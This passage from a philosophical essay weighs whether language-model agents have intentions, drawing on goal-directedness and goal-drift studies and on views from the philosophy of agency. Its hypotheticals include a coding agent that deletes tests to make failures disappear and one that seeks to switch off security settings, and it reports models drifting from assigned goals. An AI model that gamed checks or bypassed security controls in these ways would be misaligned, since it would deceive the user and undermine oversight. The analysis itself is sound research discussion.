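In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are typically off by about 10 per cent. Suppose that a random pair of blocks makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and that the model can measure well enough to reach 16.8 cm but actually reaches 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67. A less capable model could score 1 with a shorter tower if it did as well as its abilities allowed.

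The researchers tested eight models, all since surpassed by newer ones, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Models measured a block many times when the whole task was to estimate its height, but far fewer times when the estimate was only a step toward building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. In another test, the researchers made a half-built tower collapse, and the models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally more inclined to rebuild it.

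The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable disposition. But a low score doesn't show that a model wants nothing. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught it to keep its outputs short and finish promptly. A person building towers for a stranger might stop measuring early for similar reasons. The calculation also assumes that the model understands how the steps fit together. If it doesn't, it might stop measuring because it doesn't see the need.

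### Drifting from the goal

An agent also has to keep its goal while other things compete for its attention. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told models managing investments either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails from colleagues then promoted the other goal, though none directly told the model to adopt it. If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score is 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. When their instructions just asked for profits, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The scores were much lower when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal.

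Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Almost all of them kept to their goal for 30 rounds of trading. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had gradually shifted from profitable stocks to green ones. Several continued the shift, and others identified the right goal but failed to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. So part of an aim can pass from one model to another through the record of what happened. A more charitable explanation is that the models took 30 rounds of increasingly green purchases as a sign of what the firm really wanted, as a trader taking over a colleague's portfolio might.

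In another version, the researchers rewrote the original instructions after 15 rounds, changing the goal from profits to emissions without announcing it. Two models went on pursuing profits. Menon and colleagues treat this as drift, but Bratman holds that intentions resist reconsideration, and these models had been pursuing profits for 15 rounds. In a simulated emergency department, the assigned goal was to see insured patients first, even if others were sicker and might die waiting. A model that drifted from that goal may have had a steady aim that conflicted with its instructions. The scores measure how well an agent keeps to an instruction, which matters to anyone relying on it, but an agent can score badly and still have intentions of its own.

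Drift also seems to be a minor cause of failure in some very long tasks. Bai and colleagues found that their agents rarely lost track of the goal while building games, although the best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 for meeting the specification. The agents whose games people preferred had checked the results of their work by testing the running game as well as its code.

### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

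Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their example is a standard one, a mouse heading for the cheese in a maze. Its goal may be to eat that piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, to claim it for later, or to stop being hungry. Each description gives a different standard for how well the mouse is doing. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other way of pursuing it. If there is a second mouse, each may choose its route by guessing what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a particular formal model fits the animal or machine.

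They accept that comparing a system's performance with its own abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory avoid some of these problems. But an experimenter still has to choose the goal before calculating anything.

A dispositionalist can rule out some candidate goals by varying the experiment. If we swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse eats that one just as eagerly, it didn't want that particular piece. If we feed it beforehand and it still runs to the cheese, it isn't only trying to relieve hunger. Some descriptions of the goal will fit the results of every test, and perhaps there is no fact about which of them is right, just as there may be none about whether a chatbot has one desire or several. That limits how precisely we can state a goal, but it doesn't make the goal depend on the observer, since the mouse will do the same things whoever is watching. List similarly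 advises asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, and some explanations are better than others.

### Back to the reminders

Whether Nora's coding agent has the profile of someone who intends to fix the reminders depends on what happens when something goes wrong. The same was true of her plan to catch the 7:00 train.

Suppose the model decides to use a time zone package, but the office network blocks the download. It should look for another means, such as the programming language's built-in functions, but it shouldn't accept just any substitute. Deleting the tests that detect late reminders would remove the test failures but still leave people late for their meetings, so an agent that did this would have been aiming at something else.

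Suppose next that Nora mentions halfway through that the Madrid office will also use the program. A fix that works only for British time is no longer enough, so the agent should change its plan while keeping its aim. If she says instead that the firm is about to stop sending reminders, the agent should ask whether she still wants the repair.

Finally, suppose a colleague fixed the fault this morning and forgot to tell her. An agent that intends the reminders to arrive on time should test the program, find that it works and say so without editing anything. One that is merely disposed to edit code on request will edit it anyway. This is close to the test Ward and colleagues proposed and has the same weakness. The model may only have learned that programmers stop when the tests pass. Still, if the model passed in all three situations, and in many variations on them, a good explanation of its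 behaviour would have to mention the reminders.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of the last case by having GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public weights, find its way through a maze. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. So it mostly treated the key as a means to the goal, but it also had some tendency to pick up keys regardless, perhaps because keys in games nearly always have a use. The researchers could also read a rough map of the maze from the model's internal states, and its moves mostly fitted that map. Such evidence helps distinguish a model that is wrong about where the goal is from one that isn't trying to reach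 it.

An agent could also be too persistent. If the firm's security settings stopped the coding agent from editing the email file, it might look for a way to switch them off. A person's intentions normally have to fit with their other commitments, so Nora wouldn't steal a car to get to her meeting. An agent that pursues its task at the expense of everything else its user cares about persists like someone with an intention, but lacks that restraint.

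Little of this evidence concerns the long term. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the public evidence as much stronger for finishing a limited task than for managing obligations over weeks or months. Fixing the reminders in an afternoon takes much less planning than remembering in October to check that they still work after the next clock change.

### Bacteria and rewards

Barandiaran and Almendros would deny that the coding agent acts at all, however well it did in these tests. On their view, an autonomous agent must meet three conditions, and a bacterium swimming toward sugar meets them all. It continually produces and maintains itself, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings (*individuality*). This makes some things good for it, such as sugar, and others bad, such as poison (*normativity*). And it moves itself toward the sugar, unlike a speck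 of dust carried there by the current (*interactional asymmetry*).

A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, and its standards come from a training process that people designed. It also waits for a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that it comes somewhat closer to the third condition when it works in a loop, where its own output shapes what it does next. But they would say that it performs *operations*, which we can describe as serving an end, rather than actions, which have a purpose for whoever performs them.

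They are right that nothing is at stake for the coding agent the way sugar is for a bacterium. If the reminders stay late, Nora's colleagues will suffer and the agent won't. But acting for reasons probably doesn't require having something at stake. Nora can work hard to save a footpath she will never use, and her intention consists in what she is disposed to do about the footpath, not in any benefit to her body. The three conditions seem to explain what makes something alive, or gives it interests, better than they explain what makes it intend something. They would count the bacterium as an agent and exclude the nursing robot, although the robot has far more of the dispositions that go with looking for something.

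They say, in support of their view, that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This too applies less well to agents with tools, because in a loop a failed test can prompt the model, and the model may have chosen to run that test itself.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained only by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a system learns to give a better output for each input taken separately, such as the right label for a photograph. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards over a series of moves, each of which affects what it encounters next, so it can learn to do something now because of what this will make possible later.

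Pretraining falls on the supervised side, because a model's guess about the next word never changes the text it is learning from. But developers now also train models on whole tasks with tools, and reward them if the finished program works. A model trained this way can learn to run a test early because the result will be useful later, which is the kind of sensitivity Butlin has in mind. The model behind Smallville learned mainly from text and from ratings of its replies, not from whether its characters' parties succeeded. So Butlin's condition may separate two systems that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would treat alike.

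Schwitzgebel gives a system's history no such role. On his account, an inhabitant of Smallville with exactly the dispositions of a well-trained coding agent would have the same attitudes, however it acquired those dispositions. But a dispositionalist can still use a system's history as evidence of its dispositions. If developers have rewarded a model for repairs that work, it is more likely to check that the reminders now arrive on time than a model that has only learned how programmers write.
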